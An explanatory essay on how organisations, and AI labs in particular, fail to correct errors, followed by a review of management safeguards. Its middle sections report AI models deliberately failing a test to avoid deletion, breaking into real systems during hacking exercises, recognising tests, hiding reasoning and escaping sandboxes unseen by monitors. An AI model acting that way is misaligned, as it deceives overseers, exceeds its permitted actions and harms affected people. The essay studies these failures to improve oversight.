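The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many people were in a position to notice the problem. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to let misgivings like the testers' block a launch even when the figures look good.

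This case supports the premises that labs use evaluations to guide their work and that training can reward an error that looks like success, but not the premise that correction is slow. The misleading approval also came from people, not from an AI judge.

### Publishing only the best score

Labs also compare themselves with their rivals, and selective reporting can distort that comparison. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

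To measure the advantage, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high, which is more than the 17-point gap between the two copies. Meta's versions were not identical, so picking the highest scorer was partly a legitimate choice of a better model. Scoring the chosen version again with new votes would remove the part of its score that came from luck.

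Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site and had complained that its model appeared in too few votes. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their criticisms closely, but the evidence from the two identical copies is hard to dismiss.

Meta knew how many versions it had tested, so the published ranking was more likely to mislead outsiders than Meta itself. But every lab sees its rivals' scores as an outsider, and one that falls behind on an inflated ranking may copy methods that did not produce the lead. Singh and colleagues argue that benchmarks, or standard tests, heavily influence research directions and funding. Levinthal and March observe that success tends to put the managers associated with it into positions of power, which they keep long afterwards. They were writing about organisations in general, so their observation is a reason to suspect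 the same of AI labs, but not direct evidence of it.

### Claude as a reviewer of Claude

AI models now help to test themselves. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the software that evaluated those same models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its test report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, says the company ran most of the evaluations itself. Anthropic also had Claude review the section on alignment, which is how far the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

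Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how an automated check can give false reassurance. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions during hacking tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and scanned about 141,000 of them. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered that the agents had missed some. The missed transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January.

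Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first stage flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search that detects only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same partner company, so finding them again is weak evidence that the search would catch a different kind of incident.

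The missed transcripts reflect a gap in the search, and don't show that Claude and its reviewer made the same error of judgment. Evidence about favouritism is also encouraging. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether models grade a transcript more generously when told that Claude wrote it. It reports measurable favouritism in the older Haiku 4.5, but a difference of less than 0.2 points out of ten in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But a judge that doesn't favour its own work can still overlook a mistake it would make itself. The overlap that Hossain and colleagues measured between different companies' models is more relevant to shared errors, although faults in their answer key may explain much of it.

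### When a model recognises a test

A test is a reliable guide to how a model will behave in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. O'Brien reports that in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Opus 4.6 identified 80% of evaluations as tests, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

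Suppose that two successive models each misbehave in 10% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but never in tests they recognise. The older model recognises 80% of tests, so it misbehaves in 2% of all tests. The newer one recognises 95%, so it misbehaves in 0.5%. The lab would conclude that it had cut misbehaviour by three quarters, although the rate in real tasks had not changed. Running more tests would make the lab more confident in this error. If it then kept whichever training methods gave the lowest rates, it could select for models that are good at recognising tests.

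Recognising a test does sometimes change a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test containing a hidden note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. O'Brien recounts that o3 worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed. But one contrived test can't show how often this happens. In a report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal workings could largely distinguish tests from real use, but this had modest effects on its behaviour.

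Uncertainty about whether a model has recognised a test matters most when the results are good. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI lab and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. In later tests, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted. The institute called this its most encouraging finding, but could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test.

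A similar dispute followed a more alarming result. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. When UK AISI and Anthropic investigated, newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. A lab needs to know which explanation is right, because only better training would give it a reason to trust the new models.

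Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the victims of its attacks were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence, rather than dismiss it, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

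### Watching what models do

A lab can rely less on tests if it monitors its models during real work, often by having another AI model read their actions and written reasoning. But monitoring is also becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

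One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary of the findings by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, says that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

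UK AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computer environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Because the institute told the model to escape and tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, the results show what a model can hide on request but don't measure how often models hide things in practice.

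OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models improve, although its two measures are imperfect proxies. Better initial training lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what they write. Labs want both kinds of training for other reasons, so monitoring could get worse even if nobody intends it.

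### Errors that users notice and errors they don't

The GPT-4o error lasted days, while the January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months. Both involved capable labs with good reasons to look for problems, but users could see only the GPT-4o error.

A lab's errors about its model's capabilities tend to be visible. If the lab overestimates how well the model writes software, customers' programs will fail, and some customers will try a rival. When a model has many users, people notice even rare errors quickly. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had one conversation a week, a fault that people could recognise in one conversation in a million would have appeared 500 times a week.

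A fault that users can't recognise might occur as often as one they can, but go unreported. For example, a model might leave a security weakness in a program that otherwise works. Other safety errors appear only when a model has an unusual opportunity to do harm. A lab could count millions of uneventful runs as evidence of safety even if none of them gave the model such an opportunity.

Some errors about capability stay hidden too. If a lab underestimates a dangerous ability, for example because a model deliberately failed a test, customers won't complain.

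While the January break-in remained undiscovered, Anthropic assessed two new models. In April, it wrote that Mythos Preview "appears to be the best-aligned model that we have released to date". In June, it judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. These comparisons between models may well have been right, but in August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

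Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It says earlier system cards had described both faults in the models. Like OpenAI when testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o, Anthropic had a warning but didn't act on it strongly enough to prevent the harm.

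However, these incidents support only one of the five premises, that correction can be slow. They don't show a self-reinforcing error, because the published accounts don't suggest that Anthropic's confidence made its models look safer in later tests.

### What could correct a lab?

Competition corrects some errors, since a lab that misjudges what customers want will lose them. But Levinthal and March point out that customers who adapt to a product's faults make its manufacturer less likely to fix them. A programmer who learns to double-check an AI agent's claims of success protects their own project, but the lab that built the agent may never hear about the false claims.

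Competition also does little to correct errors that rivals share, because a customer who switches supplier to avoid a fault may find it in the new supplier's model too. After OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. Järviniemi and colleagues found problems similar to those of Mythos 5, though less prominent, in other companies' models.

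If customers choose AI models by their ranking, the market can reward better scores more readily than better products. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models. As the share of Arena data increased from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little.

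Outside evaluators can find what a lab has missed, and preparing for their review can help the lab find problems itself. UK AISI discovered the behaviour of Mythos 5 in its own tests. Anthropic found the January break-in because it was preparing to share transcripts with METR.

But outside evaluators often see too little. O'Brien says that they lack the time and access to test leading models rigorously. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models' awareness that they are being tested increasingly affects evaluations limited to inputs and outputs. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it had only the report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that the company redacted nothing and that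 the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers could catch a flaw in Anthropic's reasoning but would have struggled to catch a false observation.

Independent checks can also stop when they are most needed. After the incident with Mythos 5, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests to improve their security. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September. The pause was sensible, but labs did not have to stop developing models in the meantime.

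Staff can object sooner than outsiders because they see a model before its release. The GPT-4o testers objected and turned out to be right. However, they worked for the company that made the decision, and they had no measurement to set against the favourable ones. Dissent is most useful when the dissenters can run a test that would settle the question.

Tasks that a program can check provide the most dependable correction. A proof checker rejects false proofs whatever the lab believes, so the lab will soon discover if its models get worse at mathematics. But no program can confirm that a model will behave well when nobody is watching. Success on checkable tasks might even make a lab too confident about what it can't check. Levinthal and March argue that people who generalise from areas where they are competent greatly exaggerate their chances of success in other areas.

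### How long could an error last?

Observed errors have lasted from days to months:

| Level | Error | Time until exposed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts | About a month at most after the July disclosure | Preparing transcripts for METR |
| Lab | OpenAI approved a flattering update | Three days after release began | Early use and feedback |
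| Lab | Anthropic did not know of a break-in by Claude | About seven months | Preparing transcripts for METR |
| Industry | Chatbot Arena let some developers hide scores | About five months after Cohere's researchers first asked about their model's treatment | An audit by Singh and colleagues |

Problems with safeguards can last longer. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that filters against bioweapons were off for 11 months, during which contractors had 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. These cases are a biased sample because they exclude errors that nobody has discovered. The typical hidden error may therefore last much longer than the typical known one.

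A powerful lab might ignore its errors for years. Levinthal and March describe how firms with strong market positions impose their products and standards on others instead of adapting to them. These firms get better at influencing their surroundings but worse at responding to change. For example, a dominant lab might define the tests that its customers and regulators use, so a model built around the lab's mistaken idea of safety would keep passing. When outside events overwhelm such a firm's power, it may not have time to rebuild its ability to adapt. This is a general argument about powerful organisations, and nobody has shown that an AI lab has that much power.

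An industry can recover from an error even if one of its firms can't. Levinthal and March note that new organisations often replace those that have become too rigid, which may be efficient for the system as a whole. But replacement removes an error only if the newcomers don't share it. A new lab that hires from the old ones, trains its models on the output of theirs and competes on the same tests could inherit their mistakes.

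An error in a whole society could last longer still, because there may be no outsiders left to correct it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a population that learns both from its own experience and from a shared AI model, which in turn learns from the population. People treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own. Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as they give to their own. Each time old evidence travels from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

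nλ₁λ₂.

If this number is 0.9, the influence of the earliest evidence falls to about 0.5% of its original strength after 50 round trips, and new experience can correct early mistakes. If it is 1.1, that influence becomes 117 times as strong over the same 50 trips and outweighs what people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the population settles on a false belief when the number is above 1. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push it past that threshold.

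The theorem proves that the final belief will differ from the truth, but not that the difference will be large. The population settles roughly on what its early evidence suggested, which can be close to the truth when the evidence comes from many people. The result also depends on the AI adding up people's confidence as if each person were a separate witness. If it reports their average confidence instead, λ₁ is 1/n and the multiplier is λ₂, so lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than themselves.

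Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people and told them to consult an authority that secretly drew its opinions from theirs. On all four topics, the group converged on an extreme position. But the simulated people received no new evidence, so the experiment couldn't show whether facts would have changed their minds.

The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined a year of ChatGPT conversations with 167,062 users and measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards each of the three times a new version arrived, as expected from a feedback loop. Among the most active users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The researchers say they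 don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. Even if updates do narrow the range of users' ideas, that wouldn't show that users came to hold false beliefs, or that such beliefs would last.

Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, worry that advanced AI could preserve a society's values or mistakes for centuries or longer. An error with a 10% chance of being corrected each year has about an even chance of lasting seven years and a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty. For an error to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, that yearly chance would have to be no more than 0.07%. People in human institutions forget, retire, die and disagree, which makes such a low rate hard to sustain. AI systems could lower the rate because they can be copied exactly and can enforce the same rules without retiring. But someone would still have to keep rivals, outsiders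 and unexpected events from interfering the whole time. A year of chat records can't show whether the yearly chance of correction is 10% or 0.07%.

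## What safeguards does research on organisations recommend?

Researchers have proposed many ways an organisation can raise its chance of correcting a mistake in any given year. Nearly all these methods make some other kind of error more likely, and the evidence for them ranges from experiments to plausible argument.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
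| Fewer, larger, separate changes | Causal ambiguity | A bad change does more harm | Models |
| Patience with new methods | Competency traps, overreaction to noise | Bad methods last longer | Simulations |
| Protection for failed experiments | Hot stove effect | It protects careless failures too | Argument |
| Slower socialisation of newcomers | Early agreement on false beliefs | Newcomers make more mistakes | Simulation |
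| Tighter links between departments | Hidden errors | Causes are harder to trace | Argument and case studies |
| Imagined histories | Too few disasters to learn from | Conclusions depend on guesses | Argument |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Withheld bad news | Counts of reports mislead | Long use in aviation |
| Pooled experience | Small samples | Copied errors look like confirmation | Field data, some of it disputed |
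| Debriefs | Causal ambiguity, defensiveness | Staff time | Experiments, mostly on simulated tasks |
| Devil's advocacy | Unchallenged plans | Objections for form's sake | Laboratory experiments |

### Making changes that teach something

Levitt and March advise organisations to make fewer and larger changes, and to avoid making several at once. Suppose the coffee company's monthly contracts vary at random with standard deviation σ, and a new sales pitch raises the average by δ. Managers compare n months before the change with n months after it. The difference will be twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for taking it seriously, when

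n = 8σ²/δ².

If σ is 10 and the new pitch adds five contracts a month, the managers need 32 months on each side, or more than five years in total. If a larger change adds 20 contracts a month, they need only two months on each side. A company that adjusts its pitch slightly every quarter won't collect enough data between changes to tell which ones helped.

A large change also does more damage if it is wrong, and Levitt and March's advice on size is not entirely consistent. When they discuss patience, they say that reducing the "frequency or magnitude" of change often helps people understand it, but a few paragraphs later they recommend large changes over small ones. Both can be right, because a small change leaves the rest of the business familiar and a large one is easier to distinguish from noise, but a manager planning a single change has to choose between them.

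The advice to change one thing at a time applies mainly to organisations with a single stream of results. If the coffee company had 40 branches, it could introduce a new price in a random half of them, and a new pitch in a random half of the branches at each price. The managers could then measure both effects in the same months. Levitt and March support their advice with a model of a learning team and a study of how firms restructure. Neither implies that a company able to run a proper experiment should make its changes one at a time.

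### How long to persist with something new

Patience helps a company keep good methods that start badly, but it also prolongs the use of bad ones. The scheduling software in the earlier example took five months to make up for the losses incurred while learning it, so a company that gave every new program a five-month trial would discover its value. Suppose a bad program has a potential of 8, when the spreadsheet already saves 9 a month. With the same learning curve, the company would lose 21 over the trial. The good program breaks even during the trial and gains 40.5 in the rest of the year. Five-month trials are therefore worthwhile over one year only if at least 34% of new programs are good, and over two years if at least 16% are.

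Levinthal and March think most new ideas are bad, so patience with them suits a company that can screen its ideas first or expects to use the good ones for a long time.

The managers who run such trials also need a reason to take the risk. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a 20% chance of earning $1 million. The company gains $100,000 on average, but the manager has an 80% chance of a failure on their record. Levinthal and March describe two ways to encourage people to explore: large rewards for success, as with patents, and safety nets for failure, as with bankruptcy law. They think organisations are generally better at providing safety nets, though they did not test this. A safety net also protects careless managers unless someone can tell a sensible gamble from a foolish one. People in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments were poor at this, rating near misses much like successes.

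Some proposals go further and create variation on purpose. Levitt and March observe that random error in performance figures makes people believe they have failed when they haven't, which prompts them to look for better methods. They cite a 1978 paper by Bo Hedberg and Sten Jönsson on designing "semi-confusing information systems". Levinthal and March add that forgetting old lessons and communicating badly also produce experiments, nearly all of them unrewarding. If 49 out of 50 such experiments lose $3,000 each, the fiftieth has to be worth more than $147,000 to cover the losses. Unlike corrupted feedback, random confusion favours no particular belief, but a company that wants experiments can run them deliberately and keep its accounts accurate.

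Socialising newcomers more slowly is a milder way to preserve variety. Levinthal and March take the idea from March's 1991 simulation, in which fast conformity left the organisation with nothing to learn from. The risk depends on the job. A product designer may have useful ideas before absorbing the house style, but it is dangerous for a nurse not to know the medication procedure. A hospital could get part of the benefit with little risk by asking new nurses to write down what puzzles them before anyone explains it.

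### Finding errors and tracing them

Companies often tie their departments closely together because they believe this helps them learn. For example, they cut the stocks of parts between stages of production, or send customers' complaints straight to the engineers. This tight coupling reveals errors quickly but, as explained earlier, makes their causes harder to trace.

Suppose a machining department makes 100 parts a day and the assembly department draws on a stock of 500. If a machine starts cutting parts badly, assembly will not discover the problem for five days, by which time there will be 500 bad parts. Without the stock, assembly would notice the same day. But if five closely linked departments each changed something that day, managers would have to consider five possible causes and ten possible pairs of causes. A department with a stock on either side of it can concentrate on its own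 change.

According to Levinthal and March, the right balance depends on how often errors occur and how hard they are to diagnose. Tight links work better when faults are frequent and have obvious causes, such as blunt tools, while looser links suit faults that are rare and puzzling. The car-parts factories that Repenning and Sterman studied had the first kind of fault, and they improved greatly once parts stopped waiting between operations. Advocates of tight coupling reply that modern information technology makes it easier to solve problems centrally. That may be true, but managers who can see every department's figures may still not know which department caused the problem.

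Levinthal and March also describe the compromise of stopping one part of an organisation from learning so that another can learn more effectively. The five departments could stay closely linked but take turns changing their methods. If each turn lasted a month, each department could experiment only two or three times a year.

### Learning from events that hardly ever happen

Patience doesn't help with disasters so rare that a manager may never see one. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations learn from so few events. One way is to study a single event in more detail. If the coffee company loses its largest customer, managers can find out who heard the first complaint, what the repair team knew, and why the sales team expected a renewal.

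These observations are not independent, because they all concern the same customer and largely the same staff. By the formula used earlier for AI judges, ten observations with a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. A detailed study can suggest what went wrong, but it can't show how common the problem is.

Another way is to imagine histories that nearly happened. Levitt and March, citing Michal Tamuz's work on air safety reporting, note that people argue less about blame when the accident did not occur. Suppose aircraft in a region nearly collide 200 times a year, and there is normally one collision for every 2,000 near-collisions, or one a decade. If a new procedure raises the number of near-collisions to 300 a year, the authorities can see the change within a year, whereas they might need generations to see it from collisions alone.

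However, the figure of one in 2,000 is partly a guess. The region should expect a collision every two and a half years if the true figure is one in 500, and every fifty years if it is one in 10,000. Near misses are therefore much better evidence of whether a risk is rising or falling than of how large it is. March and colleagues warn that the methods they describe don't guarantee valid knowledge, or even agreement about what happened.

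An organisation can't learn from near misses that people hide. The management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame, and they usually said 2% to 5%. When she asked what share people treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. Aviation deals with this problem through confidential reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which has no power over their licences and removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. This removes much of the reason Argyris described for withholding information.

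Confidential reports are better for discovering hazards than for counting them. Suppose 1,000 near misses occur in a year and staff report 20% of them. The next year, a campaign persuades staff to report 40%, and safety improvements reduce the true number to 750. Reports rise from 200 to 300, although flying has become safer. A manager who had to reduce the number of reports could do so most easily by making staff afraid to report. It is also hard to tell from aviation's excellent safety record how much the reports contributed, because aircraft, training and navigation improved over the same decades.

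An organisation can also have the information and still fail to learn from it. NASA ran this system for aviation, yet it made the same mistake with the space shuttle's foam insulation as it had with the shuttle's rubber seals. In 2002, a piece of foam broke off the shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) notes that little investigation followed. Foam then fatally damaged Columbia during its launch in January 2003. This time investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

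### Do organisations learn more from failure?

The contrast between Atlantis and Columbia fits the findings of *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), a study of rocket launches which concluded that organisations learned more from failures than from successes. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. After one year, organisations kept an estimated 89% of what they learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they learned from a success. At those rates, about 70% of the lesson from a failure would remain after three years, compared with 4% of the lesson from a success.

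Desai recommends that organisations study small failures and near misses, and that leaders avoid stigmatising the people involved. He does not advise organisations to seek out failure.

The statistical evidence may be much weaker than it looks. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) identified a flaw in the usual method for such studies, and they list the rocket study among those that use a similar method. The method predicts each result from running totals of past successes and past failures. Bennett and Snyder applied it to invented records in which every attempt had the same 1% chance of failure, so no learning took place. The method still showed organisations learning from failure. These false effects were statistically significant about half the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

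This happens because, over an organisation's attempts up to and including its first failure, the total of past failures stays at zero while the total of past successes rises, and the only failure comes at the end. The same pattern recurs in each later stretch between failures, so within every stretch, more past successes seem to make failure more likely. The true failure rate never changes, so a false benefit from past failures has to offset this false harm in the equation.

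Bennett and Snyder repeated the test on records of American liver transplants, after replacing the real deaths with random ones. About one patient in 85 "died", and each past death appeared to improve later results about 87 times as much as each past success appeared to worsen them, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. With the real deaths, the apparent benefit was about half as large, though it would still have looked like strong evidence of learning. The false results in their invented records persisted when they used more data. The method was producing corrupted feedback, so collecting more records would only have made researchers more confident in the false results.

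Using a method that avoids the flaw, Bennett and Snyder found no direct evidence that transplant centres learned from deaths. After a patient died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of 1.1%. Earlier deaths among the previous ten operations generally made no clear difference. But transplants at a centre were about nine days apart on average, so ten operations cover only about three months, and the method would miss learning at a centre that took a year to retrain its staff. A temporary problem, such as a shortage of nurses, could also cause several deaths close together and hide any improvement.

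Bennett and Snyder did not rerun the rocket study and don't claim to have refuted it. The study's model lets the effect of old launches fade, which may reduce the problem, but its main finding is in the same direction as the false one. In Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), the prize committee takes the view that, until researchers correct the flaw, field observation is a better guide to learning from failure than these large data sets. The committee adds that the problem may affect research on experience with mergers. Field observers have generally found that organisations seldom learn from failure, although observers too can miss slow changes.

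### Learning from other people's mistakes

A study of heart surgeons is harder to dismiss on these grounds, though it uses the same two totals. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, analysed 6,516 operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years. The surgeons were learning a kind of bypass operation in which the heart keeps beating. After allowing for differences between patients, surgeons, hospitals and dates, the researchers estimated how earlier results affected a patient's odds of dying:

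- Each earlier success by the same surgeon cut the odds by about 0.7%.
- Each earlier death under the same surgeon raised them by about 19%.
- Each earlier death under a colleague at the same hospital cut them by about 3.5%.
- Colleagues' successes had no detectable effect.

The flaw that Bennett and Snyder found makes an organisation's own failures look helpful and its own successes look harmful. The surgeons' own results show the opposite, so the flaw can't easily explain them. The same pattern might appear, though, if a surgeon's cases became harder over the years in ways the records missed. The finding about colleagues' deaths is weaker because it isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

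KC and colleagues explain the results by how people assign credit and blame. Surgeons blame their own failures on circumstances, which gives them nothing to change, but blame a colleague's failures on the colleague, which suggests something to avoid. The study couldn't test this directly because its records cover deaths, not surgeons' opinions. But surgeons appeared to learn more from their own failures if they had more past successes, or if their colleagues had also had failures. According to Carnegie Mellon University, other studies of how individuals learn from failure have conflicting results, perhaps because failure both encourages and discourages learning.

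If organisations learn more from others' failures than from their own, they should gain a good deal from pooling their experience, but they often don't try. SpaceX's Falcon 1 failed on its first three launches, and The Space Review's *All things old are new again* points out that some of the causes resembled those behind the failures of rockets that first flew decades earlier.

Pooling experience also risks the echo that Levitt and March warned about. Suppose a former manager of the coffee company writes its rule about large offices into a trade handbook. Three rivals read it, send their best salespeople to large offices and win contracts there. The company then sees that four firms have had the same experience, but all four have made the same mistake. Levitt and March cite a Hans Christian Andersen story in which a hen loses one feather, and the gossip returns to her henhouse as news of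 five dead hens, in which she doesn't recognise herself. Before counting a rival's experience as support, a company should find out where the rival got the idea, and look for a firm that does something different.

### Debriefs and appointed critics

Debriefs are meant to counter the tendency to explain away one's own failures. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) define a debrief as a discussion of a specific event in which the participants work out lessons for themselves. It must use more than one source of information and be intended to improve performance rather than to judge people. The US Army has used such debriefs for decades.

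Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The average debrief took 18 minutes. They describe the main result as a 25% improvement. Their percentages match gains in percentile rank, so an average team would overtake about a quarter of its peers, not produce 25% more. If teams take 60 minutes on average to complete a task, with a standard deviation of six minutes, a debrief would save about four minutes, or 7%.

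Even so, this is a large benefit for 18 minutes' work, and the evidence for it is stronger than for any other safeguard here. The main weakness of that evidence is that 40 of the 46 samples involved simulated tasks, though the six from real settings showed a similar benefit of 0.56. Many of the studies also didn't assign people to debriefs at random. The benefit was nearly twice as large when someone rated performance subjectively as when researchers measured it objectively.

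*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021), a later review of 61 studies, found an average benefit of 0.79 across a wider range of outcomes. The two reviews' findings differ on how to run a debrief. In the earlier one, debriefs with a facilitator worked three times as well as those without, but only two samples were known to have had no facilitator. The later one found that debriefs worked especially well when teams led their own, or when people led their own using an objective record such as a video. An organisation that can't afford facilitators therefore has no good reason to give up on debriefs.

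A debrief is likely to help most when participants can recognise a good result, as they usually can in a simulator. The coffee company's telephone team could use a debrief to improve its calls to small offices, but it would probably not discover that those offices were worth visiting, because nobody taking part would have visited one.

Devil's advocacy, in which a group appoints someone to argue against its plan, can raise questions that the people carrying out the plan would not ask. Researchers have tested it mostly on small groups working on set problems in a laboratory, rather than on boards that have already spent money on a plan. An appointed critic objects to good and bad plans alike, so the objection alone doesn't show whether a plan is bad. The AI referees in Maier's account had much the same problem until an editor turned their criticisms into tests. The coffee company's managers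 can easily ignore a critic who says only that small offices might be good customers, but if the critic also proposes sending the best salespeople to a hundred of them, the company could find out whether they are.

### When safeguards work against each other

Written records and deliberate forgetting are opposite remedies. Zollo found that experienced banks with more manuals and checklists were less prone to overconfidence, while Levinthal and March value forgetting because it leads people to try new things. An organisation can avoid much of this conflict by recording the evidence for a rule along with the rule. For example, a sales manual that tells staff to "visit large offices" discourages experiments, but adding "based on one year in which we also cut prices" gives staff a reason to test the rule.

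Pooling experience also conflicts with preserving variety, since firms that adopt the same lessons have less to teach one another. Waiting for more evidence conflicts with paying attention to near misses. A company that waits for twenty results before reacting will handle noisy sales figures well, but it will respond disastrously late to a damaged rocket seal. It should be patient when one more bad result would do little harm, and react quickly when the next one could destroy the company.

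To choose a safeguard, managers also need to know which error they are making, but they may have only the corrupted feedback to judge by. A company in a failure trap needs patience, while one in a success trap needs more experiments. The coffee company's records show consistently good results with large offices and disappointing ones with small offices. Managers who relied on those records would probably choose patience and keep telephoning small offices for another year.

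## Which safeguards would work where AI supplies the feedback?

The coffee company's managers can't reliably use records shaped by their own rule to choose a safeguard. AI makes this harder when it also grades the work and writes the summaries. Even a good debrief achieves little if everyone has read the same mistaken summary. The most useful practices therefore bring in evidence that the AI did not produce or select. Each practice catches a particular kind of error, so an organisation can spend a lot on checking and still miss the mistake it is making.

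### Random audits

In a random audit, people pick results at random and compare them with an outcome that no AI has graded. For a sales email, that outcome might be whether the customer signed a contract, and for a research agent's paper, it might be the numbers a scientist gets by rerunning the code.

If a share p of results is wrong and the auditor recognises a share q of the wrong ones, the chance of catching at least one in n checks is

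1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

If 5% of results are wrong, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of including at least one wrong result. An auditor who recognises only half of the wrong results needs 119 checks for the same chance of catching one. An auditor with the same blind spot as the AI will catch none, however many results they check.

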